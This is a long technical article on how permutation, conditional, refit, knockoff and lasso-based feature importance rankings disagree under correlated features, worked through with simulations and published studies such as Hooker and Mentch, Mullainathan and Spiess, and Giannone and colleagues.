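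All three model types ranked the features in the order of their true coefficients when there was no correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked X1 and X2 above the three other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. This error appeared only when a flexible model was trained on correlated features.

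Their explanation is that shuffling forces the model to extrapolate by creating rows that could not occur, such as a pregnant man when the features include sex and pregnancy. In the three-feature example, the gap between X1 and X2 has a standard deviation of 0.45 on real rows and 1.41 after shuffling. About a third of the shuffled rows have a gap so large that fewer than 0.3% of real rows reach it. A linear model fitted to linear data still predicts correctly on those rows because the same linear relationship holds everywhere. Other models have almost no training data there, so their predictions depend on how the algorithm extrapolates.

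Hooker and Mentch trained forests on a target that depended only on X1, and included a second feature, X2, whose correlation with X1 was 0.9. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on X1 within the range of the real data, but on both features outside it. For a row with a high X1 and a low X2, a tree has no training rows nearby, so it uses the average of a leaf that extends into this empty region from the data. Depending on the tree, the training rows in that leaf may have high values of both features or low values of both. Changing X2 alone therefore changes the forest's prediction, which gives X2 a positive importance score that has no basis in the data.

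This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why X1 and X2 both rose in the ten-feature simulation, where each had a real effect. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the two features carry a stronger joint signal when they are correlated, so trees split on at least one of them more often. Neural networks trained on different samples agreed where there were data but varied widely elsewhere, and this variation also raised the loss after shuffling.

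In another version, X1 and X2 had coefficients of 0.8, which tied them with one other feature for an average rank of fourth from the bottom. Large samples eliminated the inflation when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Under strong correlation, the average rank never fell below fifth, even with 5,000 rows.

Hooker and Mentch tested four alternatives that avoid impossible rows: redrawing the feature given the others, refitting the model without it, refitting after shuffling it, and refitting after redrawing it. All four gave nearly the same ranking in every model type. Refitting after shuffling keeps the number of columns the same, so the forest's default settings don't change as they do when the analyst deletes a column.

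In a dataset of hourly bike rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high in the random forest's built-in permutation measure but low when the forest was retrained with temperature shuffled. This is probably because the dataset also records how warm it felt, which the retrained forest could use instead. Someone choosing features by the built-in measure might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year mattered more after retraining.

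These alternatives avoid extrapolation, which corrects an error, but they also stop crediting a feature for signal that it shares with others. The second effect changes what is being measured, because a fixed linear model does respond more strongly to X1 and X2 than to X3.

### What knockoffs measure

The same distinction helps in reading *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the ten-feature simulation with 1,000 datasets for each setting and compared permutation with a score based on knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no connection with the target beyond what the real features explain. The analyst replaces the feature with its knockoff and measures the rise in loss.

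Permutation in random forests again inflated the ranks of X1 and X2. The knockoff score for a linear model ranked them correctly, by coefficient, at correlations below 0.5, but ranked them lower at higher correlations. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to correlation between the features and their knockoffs. They prove that with two features whose correlation is ρ, the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is zero when ρ is at most 0.5 and 2ρ − 1 when ρ is higher. They consider this a failure of the method because they expect a knockoff to be uncorrelated with the original.

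That expectation seems too strict. A perfect draw of X1 given X2 has a correlation of ρ² with the original value, because both depend on X2. A conditional method should therefore produce some correlation, and the lower score reflects real redundancy. Knockoff scores behave oddly at low correlations, however. For a linear model and features with variance 1, the theorem implies a knockoff score of 2b² up to a correlation of 0.5, and 4b²(1 − ρ) after that. With b = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the knockoff score is 2, the same as permutation, while the conditional score is 1.5. At ρ = 0.9 the two are almost equal, at 0.40 for knockoffs and 0.38 for the conditional score. Moderate redundancy thus doesn't lower knockoff scores, while strong redundancy lowers them about as much as it lowers conditional scores.

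Liang and colleagues also tried a case in which X1 had no effect on the target but was correlated with a feature that did. Knockoff scores ranked X1 correctly at every correlation, while permutation importance in forests ranked it too high at correlations of 0.5 and above. Liang and colleagues suggest clustering correlated features, then either keeping one feature from each cluster or averaging the features within it.

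### Permuting within the data

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three ways to alter a feature without leaving the data. The first works as follows:

1. Replace each feature's values with normal scores, so that the median becomes 0, the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96, and so on.
2. Regress the chosen feature's scores on those of the other features.
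3. Shuffle the residuals across rows and add them back to the regression's predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the feature's original units, then compute the loss.

The conversion to normal scores always keeps the new values within the feature's range, whereas shuffling residuals without it can produce values such as a negative age. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they become jointly normal once each is converted to normal scores. A feature and its square would violate this condition.

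The second method replaces steps 2 and 3 with knockoffs. The third divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each row's value only between the edges of its own interval. It yields two scores, one based on the squared change in the prediction and one on the squared slope.

In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional score for X1 and X2 is 0.167 when they are independent and about 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, which is below the score of about 0.04 for the feature with a coefficient of 0.5. The first two methods came close to these values for linear models and neural networks, but varied more for forests, which also predicted less well (an R² of 0.85 against 0.99). Unrestricted permutation inflated the scores of X1 and X2 only in the forests. In the neural networks, their scores were about the same as in the independent case. Hooker and Mentch's networks did not show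 this, so how badly a network extrapolates depends on the network and its training.

The slope-based score gave X1 and X2 the same importance as the other features with a coefficient of 1. This is wrong if the goal is conditional importance, but for a linear model the score equals the permutation score divided by twice the variance of the target. It therefore comes close to measuring a fixed model's sensitivity without creating impossible rows. The score based on squared changes performed badly. Borgonovo and colleagues attribute this to remaining extrapolation, but the score would also miss the correct values for an exactly linear model, because halving the width of the intervals divides it by four.

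Extrapolation had its largest effect on a real dataset of Boston home prices, with 506 rows and 13 features. The most accurate model, a linear regression with an interaction term for every pair of features, had an R² of 0.92 on test data.

| Feature | Unrestricted permutation | Shuffled residuals of normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of land zoned for large lots | 220 | 0.72 |
| Crime rate | 95 | 0.65 |

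The variance of the target is only 84, so shuffling the zoning feature made the model far worse than predicting the average price for every home. This happened because of the product terms, where an unusual combination of two large values can push a prediction far out of range. With restricted shuffling, the property tax rate and access to highways became the top two features. Knockoffs helped less and left the zoning feature at 54. SHAP had the same problem. For a home worth $8,800, it attributed $448,000 to the tax rate, and one of the predictions used to calculate that figure was about minus a million dollars.

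The random forest's scores changed much less. Forests predict averages of training targets, so their predicted prices stay within the range of the training prices even when shuffling creates unrealistic rows. This limits the size of the error but doesn't prevent the subtler errors that inflated the importance of X1 and X2 in the simulations. A quick check is to plot the model's predictions on real rows against those on shuffled rows. If the predictions on shuffled rows spread far beyond those on real rows, the permutation ranking is unreliable.

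### Sharing credit within a group

Conditional scores avoid extrapolation but give redundant features little credit. Du and colleagues argue that this is appropriate for choosing which features to keep or measure, but not for describing where a model's predictive signal comes from. For that purpose they propose disentangled feature importance. It has three steps:

1. Convert the features into the same number of independent factors, using a mapping that moves the data as little as possible.
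2. Compute the refit or halved conditional importance of each factor. The factors are independent, so none is redundant.
3. Pass each factor's importance back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how strongly each feature varies with that factor.

For jointly normal features, the mapping uses the square root of the correlation matrix. In the three-feature example, X1 = 0.85·Z1 + 0.53·Z2 and X2 = 0.53·Z1 + 0.85·Z2, where Z1 and Z2 are independent factors with variance 1. Each factor has a coefficient of 1.38 in Y, so its importance is 1.38² = 1.9. The squares of 0.85 and 0.53 are 0.72 and 0.28, so X1 gets 72% of the first factor's importance and 28% of the second's, or 1.9 in total. X2 also gets 1.9, and X3 gets 0.36. The scores add up to the full 4.16.

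SAGE gives the same scores here, and conditional SAGE matches disentangled importance whenever no more than two normally distributed features in a linear model are correlated. The scores can differ when more features are correlated. Disentangled importance takes less compute because it doesn't use feature coalitions or a separate model for each feature.

In one of the paper's simulations, the target was 5·X1 plus noise, and X2 had no effect but a correlation of 0.8 with X1. In theory, refit importance gives X1 a score of 9 out of a total signal of 25, while disentangled importance gives 17 to X1 and 8 to X2. Random forest estimates showed this pattern. As with conditional SAGE, X2's score means that it carries information about the target, not that the best model uses it. Du and colleagues say that a high score doesn't make a feature indispensable.

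The method also depends on the choice of mapping. If Y = X1, the square-root mapping gives X1 and X2 half of the signal each as their correlation approaches 1. When X2 is an exact copy of X1, Du and colleagues instead use one factor for the shared value and an unrelated factor to fill the second place, which gives each copy all of the signal. They acknowledge that changing the mapping changes the quantity being estimated, and recommend reporting the choice and testing other settings. They also warn that the mapping is hard to estimate when there are many features and few rows.

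The new method was applied to 611 samples of HIV, with 832 features in 14 groups, to predict resistance to an antibody. The highest-scoring groups described the site where the antibody binds, the sites that vary along with it, and nearby sugar attachments. These groups are correlated, so a conditional method might treat much of their shared signal as redundant. An earlier analysis of the same data with a different importance measure also found binding-site and sugar-related features central, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the new method.

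### Perturbing groups to test for redundancy

An analyst who sees a sparse ranking and a perturbation ranking disagree can test whether redundancy is the cause:

1. Cluster the features by their correlations.
2. Perturb each cluster as a unit, or refit without it.
3. Score the sparse model by cluster too, using the variance of each cluster's combined contribution to the prediction.
4. Compare the new rankings.

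In the three-feature example, the clusters are X1 with X2, and X3 alone.

| Method | X1 and X2 together | X3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 7.6 | 0.72 |
| Conditional | 7.6 | 0.72 |
| Refit | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| Lasso, λ = 1 (variance of contribution) | 0.85 | 0 |
| Best pair (variance of contribution) | 3.61 | 0.36 |

Every method now ranks the correlated pair first, so the methods disagreed about order only because of redundancy. Two random rankings of two clusters would agree half the time. In this example the agreement follows from the formulas, but on real data the analyst should compare the agreement with chance, since grouping leaves fewer items to rank and so makes chance agreement more likely.

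When permuting a cluster, the analyst has to shuffle all its columns in the same row order. Shuffling X1 and X2 separately would break their correlation, bring back the impossible rows, and give a score of 5.8 instead of 7.6. Hooker and Mentch point out that no combination of the single-feature scores they study recovers the joint importance of a pair. The most reliable check they know of is removing or permuting pairs together, then retraining.

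*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) shows why group scores are more stable than individual ones. In one experiment, the target depended on one feature, whose correlation with a second feature varied. The first feature got nearly all the importance when the two were uncorrelated, and each got half when they were perfectly correlated. The importance of the pair stayed the same, apart from random noise.

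In a scikit-learn documentation example using breast cancer data, a random forest classified about 97% of test cases correctly, yet permutation importance indicated that none of its features mattered. The documentation suggests clustering the features by Spearman correlation, choosing a threshold, and retraining with one feature from each cluster. If accuracy hardly falls, the discarded features were redundant for that kind of model. Retraining produces a sparse model but doesn't explain the original one, and the choice of feature from each cluster is partly arbitrary. Perturbing whole clusters instead keeps the original model.

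The clusters may also be correlated with each other, which causes the same problem for groups as for individual features. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends permuting groups when they are nearly uncorrelated, because it is faster, and refitting the model when they are not. The analyst can also merge strongly correlated clusters by lowering the correlation threshold, though this reveals less about individual features.

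Pairwise correlations can miss redundancy. U and U² have a correlation of zero, so they would fall into separate clusters. The sum of five independent features with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.45 with each of them, but any one of the six follows exactly from the other five. A better check is to predict each feature from all the others with a flexible model. If the model explains most of a feature's variance, that feature belongs in a group with the ones that predict it. If the two rankings still disagree after this grouping, the cause is probably something other than redundancy.

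## Whether either ranking survives retraining

A sparse ranking and a perturbation ranking cannot be expected to match each other more closely than each matches its own retrained version. If a lasso keeps different features on every new sample, some of its disagreement with a permutation ranking is noise.

### Measuring each ranking against itself

An analyst can measure this noise as follows:

1. Draw a new training set from the available rows, either with replacement (a bootstrap sample) or by taking a random half.
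2. Retrain both models with new random seeds, and repeat any tuning, such as the choice of the lasso's penalty.
3. Compute both rankings, with the same held-out rows for every perturbation ranking.
4. Repeat these steps at least twenty times.
5. Average one agreement measure over pairs of sparse rankings, pairs of perturbation rankings, and pairs with one of each.

A sparse ranking and the perturbation-based ranking it is compared with should come from different training runs, because a quirk of one sample can shift both in the same direction.

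Suppose that, across retrained models, the average correlation is 0.5 between sparse rankings and 0.9 between perturbation rankings. If each ranking is a fixed order plus independent noise, the correlation between the two kinds can reach only about √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67. A measured correlation of 0.62 would mean that noise explains most of the disagreement, while 0.2 would mean that the methods rank the features differently even after accounting for noise. The square-root rule is exact for ordinary correlations between scores and approximate for ranks.

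Resampling makes a ranking look more stable than it is, because every sample comes from the same dataset. In the three-feature example, the best pair is X3 with either X1 or X2, which are interchangeable. On two fresh datasets, best-subset selection picks the same pair half the time, however large the datasets are. On two bootstrap samples of one dataset, it picks the same pair about two-thirds of the time on average, because either X1 or X2 fits that dataset slightly better by chance. Splitting the data into separate halves avoids this bias, but each model has only half the rows.

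### Ten lassos on house prices

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) gave the best-known demonstration of lasso instability. They predicted the logarithm of home values from 150 variables in the 2011 American Housing Survey, randomly dividing 51,808 homes into ten parts and fitting a lasso to each. Every fit left out more than half of the variables, but the omitted variables changed from part to part, with few stable patterns. The R² stayed roughly constant. Mullainathan and Spiess attribute the instability to correlated variables, such as a home's floor area and number of rooms, which can substitute for each other in prediction.

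Mullainathan and Spiess explain in their online appendix that they chose one penalty in advance and used it for all ten fits, so the differences could not come from tuning. They add that repeating the tuning within each part would give similar results.

Their chart shows only whether each coefficient is zero, so a variable whose coefficient hovers near zero looks unstable even if its rank barely moves. The chart is strong evidence that the list of selected variables is unstable, but weaker evidence that the top few ranks are.

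A stable selection can also be wrong. Mullainathan and Spiess cite a result by Zhao and Yu that the lasso finds the right variables in large samples only if the irrelevant variables are not even moderately related to the relevant ones. The earlier example, in which Y = X1 + X2 and X3 is a noisy copy of Y, violates this condition. With enough data, the lasso keeps X3 at every penalty that keeps any feature, so it would select X3 each time it was retrained, even though X1 and X2 predict Y perfectly without it.

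### Making the selection more stable

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso's penalty. In the three-feature example with λ = 1, the lasso gives X1 and X2 equal coefficients with unlimited data. In a finite sample, their covariances with Y differ by chance, and the lasso drops one of them if the difference exceeds about 0.095. With noise of variance 4, a normal approximation suggests that this happens in about a third of samples of 100 rows and in fewer than 1% of samples of 1,000. Adding 0.2 × (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) to the objective raises this threshold to about 0.39, and a difference that large is rare even with 100 rows.

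The ridge penalty does this by pulling the coefficients of correlated features towards each other, which is a mistake if their effects differ. Wang, Nan and colleagues (2011), in *Random Lasso*, give the example of eggs, which are rich in both protein and cholesterol. The two would be highly correlated in data on egg consumption, but their effects on health are quite different.

Wang and colleagues propose a method with two rounds of lasso fits:

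1. Draw many bootstrap samples and fit a lasso to each, using a random subset of the features. A feature's importance is the absolute value of its average coefficient, counting zero whenever a fit leaves it out.
2. Repeat the process, but give more important features a higher chance of entering each subset. The final coefficients are the averages from this round.

Some of the random lasso's subsets contain only one of two correlated features, so each can be selected without the other. In one simulation with 50 rows, ten relevant features had correlations of 0.9, half with coefficients of 3 and half with coefficients of −2. The average prediction error beyond the noise, as a share of the noise variance, was 0.67 for the lasso, 0.56 for the elastic net and 0.30 for the random lasso. When eight correlated features all had the same coefficient, the elastic net usually did better. These figures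 measure accuracy, not stability. The random lasso is also less sparse, because a coefficient averaged over hundreds of fits is rarely exactly zero. Wang and colleagues therefore count a feature as selected only if the absolute value of its average coefficient is greater than 1/n, where n is the number of rows.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, runs a selection method, usually the lasso, on many random halves of the data and keeps the features selected in at least, say, 75% of them. This removes features that enter by chance, but it can also remove useful features that substitute for each other. If the method is best-subset selection limited to two features, X1 and X2 in the three-feature example split the selections between them. In about half of all datasets, neither would reach 75%, and the final list would contain only X3, although X1 and X2 carry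 most of the signal. Counting how often the method selects at least one member of a correlated cluster avoids this problem.

### Near-optimal models

Retraining samples a few of the models that an analyst might have obtained. Another approach is to consider every model that predicts well enough. Fisher and colleagues define the near-optimal models as those in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. This set is often called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's permutation importance across the set:

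**model class reliance of j = [lowest score of j, highest score of j] among near-optimal models**

In the three-feature example, let the noise have variance 1, so that the best linear model has a loss of 1, and let ε be 0.05. The near-optimal set then includes these two models, each with a loss of 1.05:

- Model A: 1.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 + 0.6·X3
- Model B: 0.5·X1 + 1.5·X2 + 0.6·X3

Model A's permutation scores, as differences in loss, are 4.35 for X1, 0.72 for X3 and 0.55 for X2. Model B has the same scores, but with those of X1 and X2 swapped. The formula 2 × b² × variance is slightly inaccurate here because these models are not least-squares fits. Across all near-optimal linear models, the scores of X1 and X2 each range from 0.55 to 4.35, while the score of X3 ranges from 0.45 to 0.99.

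The lower end of X1's range reaches zero when ε reaches 0.19, which is X1's refit importance, because a model without X1 is then accurate enough to join the set. More generally, if the reference model is the best in the class, a feature's range includes zero whenever its refit importance within that class is no larger than ε. The upper end measures how heavily an accurate model could rely on the feature, which refit importance does not measure.

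Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied flexible models that predicted its scores from public records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class depends on those features as much as COMPAS does.

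Separate ranges for each feature can mislead because their extremes may not occur together. In the example, X1 and X2 can each score as low as 0.55, but no near-optimal model has both scores that low. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each near-optimal model's reliance on all features at once. The near-optimal set also changes with the sample, so *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) combines importance across the near-optimal sets from many bootstrap samples.

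### The impossibility result

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can meet three conditions at once when near-optimal models disagree. They define the conditions as follows:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model.
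- It is **complete** if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

Suppose feature j scores higher than feature k in model f but lower in model f′. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Either order contradicts the scores of one model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

The proof is short because its premise, that two models order a pair of features oppositely, directly implies that no single list can match both. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof with the software Lean, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise but not that the premise holds for a given dataset.

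They argue that the premise holds when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the features in any model that uses them unequally gives another model that has the same expected loss but ranks them in the opposite order, as with models A and B. For features that differ in their effects, whether the premise holds depends on how much extra loss the analyst tolerates and how far apart the effects are. The paper's evidence on this is inconsistent. In one table, two features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2 change order in 48% of comparisons, while in another they never change order in what appears to be the same setting.

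Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and report that 68% had unstable importance rankings. They call this "attribution instability" in the abstract, but in the introduction they say that the most important feature changed after retraining with a new seed, which would be a stronger finding. The survey covers SHAP rankings, so it does not directly show how often permutation or refit rankings change.

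The paper's claims about the size of the problem are less secure than its theorem. For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues derive that the dominant feature in a correlated group should get 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the others, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this gives 5.3, but the measured ratios of tree splits ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. They say the formula gives only the order of magnitude.

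They claim that the ratio is infinite for the lasso at any positive correlation because the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. But in the three-feature example, with unlimited data and λ = 1, the lasso gives X1 and X2 coefficients of 0.47 each, so the ratio is 1 despite a correlation of 0.9. In finite samples, the ratio is infinite only when the lasso drops one of these two features. Wang and colleagues make the weaker claim that the lasso tends to keep "one or a few" of a group of highly correlated features, which fits the example better. The impossibility theorem still holds after this correction, because small differences between samples can make X1's coefficient larger in one fit and X2's larger in another.

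### Averaging across models

Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them, and reports a tie if the data do not clearly separate two features. For each pair, the analyst computes

**Z = average difference in importance / (standard deviation of the difference / √number of models)**

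and treats the pair as tied if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96.

In simulations with correlated features, pairs of features changed order in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models and in 3% to 4% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. But two measures of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset still changed order about 30% of the time with 25 models, and the paper's formula gives a suggested number of about 120.

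Changing only the seed does not show how much a ranking depends on the dataset. If one dataset happens to favour X1 slightly, averaging enough models trained on it will break the tie between X1 and X2 in favour of X1, although a new dataset might favour X2. An analyst who wants to make a claim about the data-generating process should therefore resample the rows as well as change the seed.

Averaging a sparse ranking across fits also removes its sparsity, which is why the averaged ranking is more stable. If half the best-subset fits in the three-feature example give X1 a coefficient of 1.9 and the other half give that coefficient to X2, both features have an average coefficient of 0.95.

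*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) argues that analysts should average the models' predictions and then compute feature importance for the combined model. Averaging importance scores reduces their random variation but not each model's excess loss, which is how much worse the model predicts than the best possible one. Averaging predictions reduces excess loss for any convex loss, such as squared error, because the models' errors partly cancel. Paillard and colleagues expect excess loss to be the main source of error in importance scores for flexible models such as neural networks, which need a lot of data to approach the best possible predictions.

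Models A and B show the difference. Their average is the best possible model, X1 + X2 + 0.6·X3, so its loss is 1 instead of 1.05. The table gives the scores of X1, assuming for refit importance that retraining without X1 produces the best model available.

| Score of X1 | Model A | Model B | Average of the scores | Score of the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 4.35 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 2 |
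| Refit | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Marginal SAGE | 2.78 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| Conditional | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Refit importance is too low by the full model's excess loss, which is 0.05 for both models here, and averaging the scores cannot correct this. In practice, the reduced model also has some excess loss, which may offset part of the error.

SAGE values sum to the model's total improvement in loss, so averaging the values from models A and B gives a total that is 0.05 too low. The effect on X1 is small because half of it goes to X2.

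Conditional importance is the same under both kinds of averaging. Redrawn rows have the same distribution as real ones, so under squared loss the terms containing the model's squared predictions cancel. The expected score is then linear in the predictions, so averaging before or after scoring gives the same result. The two could differ with another loss function or an inaccurate sampler. Paillard and colleagues also report that the benefit of averaging models varies between importance measures.

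Caraker and colleagues prove that their average is the best unbiased estimate of the importance a feature has, on average, in a single trained model. This is compatible with the advice to average models instead, because Paillard and colleagues are estimating the importance a feature has in the best possible model. An average permutation score of 2.45 for X1 is correct for models A and B, but too high for the best model.

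### Auditing one deployed model

An auditor who examines one deployed model may have no reason to consider models that nobody deployed. If a bank uses model A to refuse loans, X1 matters more than X2 to its decisions, whether or not model B exists. Such an auditor can drop the stability condition, which makes a faithful and complete ranking possible as long as no two scores are equal.

Caraker and colleagues partly accept this. They distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Yet they also compare auditing a single model for reliance on a proxy for race to a coin flip, saying the result depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance. That is a mistake because the seed changes the model's actual reliance, so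 two auditors who examine models A and B can reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

The same problem affects their example of a borrower who must be told why a lender refused a loan. Income and debt-to-income ratio are highly correlated, so the main reason may change if the lender retrains its model. Caraker and colleagues would report the two as joint reasons. That describes the lender's training method fairly, but it could misstate why this particular model rejected this application.

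Some stability requirements still apply to a single model. Its ranking should change little when the auditor repeats the shuffles or uses different held-out rows, and a sparse surrogate should keep mostly the same features when the auditor refits it to new samples of the model's predictions. If the bank retrains its model every month, the auditor also has to repeat the audit or show that the result holds across retrained versions.

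Undeployed models matter again if the auditor asks whether the bank could have avoided relying on a feature. If the lower end of that feature's model class reliance is close to zero, a nearly as accurate model would have relied on it very little. Even a stable ranking of the deployed model's features cannot show this.

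## Causes of disagreement other than redundancy

A sparse ranking and a perturbation ranking can disagree even if both are stable across retraining and no feature duplicates another. The features in the examples below are independent unless stated otherwise, so redundancy cannot cause the disagreement.

### Many small effects

Let Y be the weighted sum of 100 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, plus noise. The signal has a variance of 100 × 0.1² = 1. Each feature has a permutation score of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so all 100 tie. Any ten features explain 10% of the signal's variance.

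A sparse method that keeps ten of the 100 features therefore picks them by chance. Lists from two fresh datasets would share one feature on average, as two random lists would. Correlated features also make the selection unstable, but dropping some of them raises the loss only a little. Here, retraining without the 90 dropped features raises the loss by 0.9, whereas it wouldn't rise at all if those 90 were copies of the ten that remain.

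The analyst has to drop all 90 features together, because retraining without just one raises the loss by only 0.01. Testing the features one at a time at the 5% level would detect only about a third of them, because with noise of variance 4 and 1,000 rows, each coefficient is about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

### The illusion of sparsity

Economists disagree about how often real data look like this. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, compared sparse and dense models on six well-known datasets. In their Bayesian regression, each coefficient has a probability q of being non-zero, and every value of q is equally likely before the data come in. The non-zero coefficients follow a normal distribution, and a small variance shrinks them strongly. The method estimates q and the variance separately, whereas the lasso uses one penalty both to shrink coefficients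 and to remove them.

| What the model predicts | Predictors | Rows | Most likely share of predictors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 | All |
| US equity premium | 16 | 68 | All, but the evidence is weak |
| US stock returns | 144 | About 1.4 million | Between the extremes |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Close to none |
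| Court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | All |

Giannone and colleagues call the apparent success of short lists of predictors an "illusion of sparsity". In their analysis, only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. One predictor, the square of income, had a 65% probability of inclusion, and the next most likely had about 10%. For industrial production, the best models had about 30 predictors, but the data did not show which 30.

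Models with at most five or ten predictors also tended to predict new data worse, except for murder rates. The loss was small for the equity premium, where accuracy hardly depended on the number of predictors, and for stock returns, where every method had a mean squared error of about 0.97.

In simulations with 100 predictors that all had an effect, the lasso kept far too few. The Bayesian method recovered the true share when the predictors explained a quarter or half of the variance, but it tended to find too few when they explained only 5%. A bias towards dense models therefore does not obviously explain the results on real data.

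Fava and Lopes (2020) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that the finding depends on the prior. They reanalysed five of the six datasets and replaced the prior's normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which allows a few large coefficients among many small ones. With the heaviest tails they tried, the number of court-ruling predictors with an inclusion probability above 50% fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, only seven of the 130 predictors passed that threshold.

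Fava and Lopes also added two columns of random noise to each dataset. The inclusion probabilities of these columns were 2% and 4% in the murder data, 56% and 55% in the growth data, and 71% and 48% in the equity-premium data. This shows that a high inclusion probability is poor evidence that a predictor matters. The result is weaker evidence that the prior favours dense models, at least for the equity premium, where 68 rows barely moved q from its prior average of 50%. Fava and Lopes tried only one pair of noise columns per dataset. They agree with the original paper that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence.

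Part of the dispute is about whether a coefficient is exactly zero or just very small, which matters little for importance. A standardised feature with a coefficient of 0.01 has a permutation score of 0.0002, so a model predicts almost equally well with or without it. The data may be insufficient to determine whether the coefficient is exactly zero, but they can be used to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only a short list of features.

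Even a clear advantage for the dense model would not prove that most features have an effect. In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu (2025) prove that when signals are weak enough, ridge regression beats a rule that ignores every feature over a wide range of penalties, while the lasso cannot beat that rule at any penalty. This can happen even if most true coefficients are zero, because the lasso cannot reliably tell real signals from false ones, while ridge gives every feature some weight. Five of their six datasets came from Giannone and colleagues, and Shen and Xiu conclude that weak signals, not necessarily a lack of sparsity, may explain the lasso's poor results.

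*The Risk of Machine Learning* (2017) also finds that the better method depends on how the effects are distributed. Ridge performs better than the lasso when no effect is exactly zero. Keeping only the effects that pass a significance test works best when many effects are zero and the rest are clearly separate from them.

Two finance papers show how much the set of candidate features matters. In *The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026), a prior that favours few factors made a model of asset prices less accurate. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) also found that a dense model did better with fewer candidate factors, but a sparse one did slightly better with the largest set. The sparse model's Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility) was 3.59, against 3.53 for the dense model. A gap this small is weak evidence that the sparse model is better, but it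 shows that a dense model's advantage can disappear as the candidate set grows.

### How the analyst codes the features

The same data can be sparse in one set of features and dense in another. In the 100-feature example, replacing the features with their average would capture the whole signal in one feature. Giannone and colleagues therefore limit their claim to predictors in their original form.

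Categorical features are a more common example. Suppose a third of customers live in each of three regions, and average spending is 1 in the North and 0 in the South and West. A regression represents the regions with two yes-or-no columns and treats the third region as the baseline. Its predictions are the same whichever region is the baseline, but the number of features it needs can change. If the South is the baseline, the North column has a coefficient of 1 and the West column has a coefficient of 0, so one feature is enough. If the North is the baseline, the South and West columns both have coefficients of −1, so the model needs both.

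Permutation scores for single columns also change with the baseline. With the South as baseline, the North scores 0.44 and the West scores 0. With the North as baseline, the South and West both score 0.44, and shuffling them separately creates customers who live in two regions at once. Shuffling the original region variable avoids these problems and gives 0.44 under either coding. An analyst can check a sparse ranking by changing the baseline and refitting the model.

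In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) re-examined three published studies that used lasso-type methods to select control variables. They found that choices that don't affect the ordinary least squares estimate of an effect, such as the baseline category, could move the lasso-based estimate by two standard errors or more. In a study of abortion and violent crime, the estimate ranged from −0.22 to −0.11 depending on which redundant columns the analyst dropped. The paper does not cover importance rankings, but if the estimate moves this much, the selected controls or their coefficients must have changed.

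The paper also proposes two tests of sparsity. One checks whether the lasso's squared error exceeds that of least squares by more than sparsity would allow, and the other checks whether the two methods' estimates differ by more than sparsity would allow. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three studies, one of which uses the same crime data in which Giannone and colleagues found their only clearly sparse model. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Kolesár and colleagues studied violent and property crime as well as murder and used a slightly different set of controls.

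### Interactions

A linear surrogate for the exclusive-or of two fair coins gives both coins a coefficient of zero, and a lasso fitted to the target itself does the same when it has plenty of data. But shuffling either coin makes a perfect model wrong half the time, so each coin has a permutation score of 0.5.

Shuffling both coins together gives a score of 0.5, the same as shuffling either one alone. For independent features in a model without interactions, the joint score is the sum of the separate scores, which would be 1 here. The lower score shows that the two features interact in the model.

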